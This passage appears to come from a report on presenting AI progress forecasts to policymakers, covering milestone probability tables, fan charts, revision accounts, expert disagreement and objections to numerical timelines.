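| Growth of the measure | Probability | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3 months | 30% | August 2028 |
| Doubles every 4 months | 25% | March 2029 |
| Doubles every 7 months | 25% | November 2030 |
| Doubles every 4 months, then stops at 10 times today's level | 20% | Never |

The next table shows this forecast in three formats. The columns for the measure give the values a fan chart would plot, with today's level set to 1. The fifth column gives a distribution over dates, and the last gives the cumulative probability by the end of each year.

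| End of | Measure, 10th percentile | Measure, median | Measure, 90th percentile | Milestone reached during the year | Milestone reached by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 2028 | 10 | 64 | 256 | 30% | 30% |
| 2029 | 10 | 512 | 4,096 | 25% | 55% |
| 2030 | 10 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 25% | 80% |
| Not by the end of 2030 | | | | 20% | |

The fan chart suits this forecast badly. A reader has to find where each line crosses 100, the milestone, and remember that the upper edge of the fan gives the earliest date. At the end of 2028 the band runs from 10 to 256, but it doesn't show the 30 percent chance of having passed 100 by then. By 2030 most of the fan covers levels far beyond the milestone, where the measure may no longer mean much. The chance that the milestone never arrives appears only as a flattening of the lower edge.

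The distribution over dates is clearer, but its peak can mislead. The most likely date is August 2028, yet there is a 70 percent chance that the milestone comes later or never. The median is March 2029. There is no mean, because a fifth of the probability has no date. The last column is the easiest to use. For example, if a law will take effect at the end of 2028, there is a 70 percent chance that it will do so before the milestone.

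These figures depend on the threshold as much as on the growth rate. If the milestone needs a thousandfold rise, every path needs 3.3 more doublings, and the chance of reaching it by the end of 2029 falls from 55 to 30 percent. The starting level is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a four-month doubling time, a 10 percent change in that time moves the milestone date by less than three months, while a 2.3-fold change in the starting level moves it by almost five.

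Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measured the doubling time during the easier increase would expect the milestone too soon.

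Progress on the measure may also not carry over to the work that matters. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. None of the three formats can show these doubts, so a publisher has to state them beside the table.

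### Proposals for publishers

The table grades seven proposals by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Proposal | Best support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities by year, with median and mode labelled | Experiment, indirectly | Experiments have tested values at fixed dates, not tables of dates |
| Wide bands | Experiment and track record | The effect on readers was small |
| Scenarios tied to percentiles | Argument | No experiment compares scenarios with and without probabilities |
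| Correlated drivers shown openly | Argument | AI forecasters have little data for estimating the correlations |
| Yearly account of revisions by cause | Track record, from pensions | Nobody knows how many readers use it |
| Regular evaluation of past forecasts | Track record, from central banks | Few AI forecasts have come due |
| Experts' disagreement shown apart from their own uncertainty | Experiment, indirectly | The experiment used inflation forecasts |

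LEAP's forecast of AGI shows why a table of probabilities by year would help. Its median date is 2050, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that this date is conditional. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050, 60 percent by 2065, and 20 percent that it does not happen this century. The chance therefore reaches 50 percent around 2057, seven years after the date people quote. (This is approximate, because the medians come from separate answers.)

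Labelling the median and the mode takes a publisher almost no effort. After newspapers mixed up the two in January, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently.

Wide bands have the best support, since readers who saw a 90 percent fan chart became less overconfident about their own forecasts, and forecasters' bands have often been too narrow. AI forecasters already widen their bands by judgement, but mostly toward later dates. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60 and 80 percent. Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Three months later, METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research surprised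 the group by pointing to earlier dates. Forecasters who widen a band should ask what could make the event come sooner as well as what could delay it.

A scenario is easier to interpret if its publisher states its percentile. In the worked example, the scenario in which the milestone arrives in August 2028 could be labelled "30 percent chance of being this fast". A forecaster with a simulation can also write the story around a run whose date falls at the 10th percentile, instead of stacking favourable assumptions as pension actuaries do. The run is already a consistent path, and its place in the distribution is known. Using two runs with the same date and different causes helps keep readers from taking one story as the only way to get there. Taylor also recommends the European Central Bank's practice of keeping a library of scenarios under continuous review, so that staff do not have to invent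 them during a crisis.

Correlation between the drivers of AI progress mainly affects the late end of a date forecast. Suppose that computing power, better algorithms and AI's own help with research each add an average of one doubling a year to the measure, with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings. Together they average one doubling every four months, as in the middle of the worked example. If the three drivers are independent, the 80 percent range for a hundredfold rise is 20 to 38 months. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 18 to 55 months. The real drivers are probably correlated, because the same investors pay for chips and researchers, and better AI speeds up work on algorithms. A forecaster who can't estimate the correlation can still publish both ranges.

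An account of revisions should give the size of each cause's effect, as the Trustees do for the programme's shortfall. Taylor did the same for April 2026 inflation, which was 2.8 percent against the Bank's February forecast of 2.0, and attributed almost all of the difference to energy. For AI, the causes could be new measurements, changes to the model, the milestone or judgements, and the passage of time. The passage of time needs its own line because its effect can be large. If the milestone in the worked example has not arrived by the end of 2028, the three-month path is ruled out. The median then moves from March 2029 to November 2030, which a headline would probably call a 20-month delay, and the chance that the milestone never arrives rises from 20 to 29 percent.

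A yearly account alone may be too slow. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would come too late if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and the AI Futures Project plans to update its forecasts every quarter. A short table every quarter and a full account once a year would provide both timely updates and detail.

Regular evaluation could begin with forecasts whose outcomes are already known. Epoch AI reports that the median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity during 2025, a 30 percent chance for biological and similar weapons, and a 65 percent chance for model autonomy. All three ratings rose. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. These forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from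 answering "50 percent" every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone, but the same calculation over a hundred would be informative.

Evaluators also need to choose questions that people with short and long AI timelines would answer differently. In the same survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the test scores about equally well. The two groups may disagree mainly about what the tests mean, in which case more test scores will not settle who is right about when human-level AI will arrive. Forecasts of how much AI research AI systems do by themselves would be a better way to compare the two views, if AI companies publish the data.

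### Disagreement and doubt in risk estimates

A range of expert opinion can represent either the disagreement between experts or the uncertainty each expert feels. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts. Since variances add, a chart of only one would show a spread about 71 percent as wide as the total (the square root of one half), and readers could mistake it for the total. Readers of the dot plot in McMahon's experiment made this kind of mistake. Publishers should therefore show the two separately and label them.

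This is harder for a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't. An expert who says "5 percent" has already expressed uncertainty about the outcome, so a range around that figure usually describes how far the estimate might move with more evidence. Suppose one expert would say 5 percent whatever she learned, while another thinks the risk is 9.9 percent if safeguards fail under pressure and 0.1 percent if they hold, and puts even odds on each. Both give 5 percent today, but only the second has identified research that would change the estimate. Asking experts for estimates under two or three stated conditions reveals this difference, and LEAP's separate figures for slow and rapid progress are a start.

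Conditional estimates can also show why experts disagree. In the study of economic effects, Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how fast AI would improve. Closer tracking of AI progress would therefore do little to reduce that disagreement.

An average can hide the disagreement between groups. The concerned group's 20 percent and the sceptics' 0.12 percent average about 10 percent, which neither group believes. A minister who trusts both groups equally should use the average to calculate expected losses, but should also know that settling the dispute would either double the figure or cut it to almost nothing. A publisher can print the average and both groups' estimates in one line.

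### Objections

Some critics think it is a mistake to put numbers on AI timelines because nobody knows the underlying distribution. Sarma and colleagues rate specific timeline predictions as a signal of low robustness. They cite an analysis of 95 past predictions in which experts' forecasts resembled both those of non-experts and predictions that had already failed. They also take seriously the possibility that the field has yet to agree on what counts as evidence. Readers could mistake a figure such as 55 percent for a measurement when it is a guess.

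A government that refuses to use numbers still has to decide how much to spend. Suppose a programme costs £1 billion and would prevent £10 billion of losses if a milestone arrives by 2030. The programme is worth paying for if the chance of that is above 10 percent, so forecasts of 30 percent and 80 percent both justify it. A rough probability is enough for many decisions, and refusing to give one leaves officials to guess. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed, a trade-off that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

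The objection is stronger when estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, as 0.12 and 20 percent easily could. Readers can then see from the numbers that the decision depends on whom to believe, but not which choice is right. Such cases are better suited to the advice of Sarma and colleagues, who favour measures that are useful on any timeline, such as government expertise and the ability to test AI systems. Scenarios help to find such measures, while probabilities are more useful for choosing between measures that compete for the same money. Publishers can reduce the false precision by rounding to the nearest 5 or 10 points and saying whether a figure comes from past frequencies, a model or judgement.

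A more practical objection is that policymakers want one figure. A report can give them the probability by a useful date instead of a single year. "A 55 percent chance by the end of 2029" is still short, and unlike "2029" it includes the uncertainty. The date should depend on the decision. A department that needs three years to pass a law and hire staff should ask for the chance within three years.

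Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, estimates the value of writing a book without using a central date for transformative AI. He thinks a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI by then, so a book keeps roughly 80 percent of its expected value. He also observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, when people who have heard of *AI 2027* will judge its authors by the title.

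Forecasts can also change what they forecast. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip companies planned around it, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A short AI timeline might attract investment that brings the date forward, or it might alarm governments into slowing AI down, in which case the forecast would look wrong because its warning had worked.

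A forecast based on a stated baseline, such as current law for Social Security or the AI Futures Project's fastest feasible pace, leaves out the policy response, so readers also need the unconditional figure. If the chance of a milestone by the end of 2029 is 55 percent at full pace, and there is a 40 percent chance that governments or companies slow development enough to delay it beyond then, the overall chance is 33 percent. With both figures, a minister can see what to expect and how much difference a slowdown would make. Sarma and colleagues point out that a 20 percent chance of an event, given alone, gives a decision-maker little idea of whether a particular action would change it.

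No format can remove the bias of a forecaster who gains from predicting a particular date. An AI company raising money has reasons to predict an early date, and Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Conditional forecasts also make it easy to excuse wrong predictions, so a publisher should include some forecasts for the next six to 12 months, which readers can check and policy has little time to affect.
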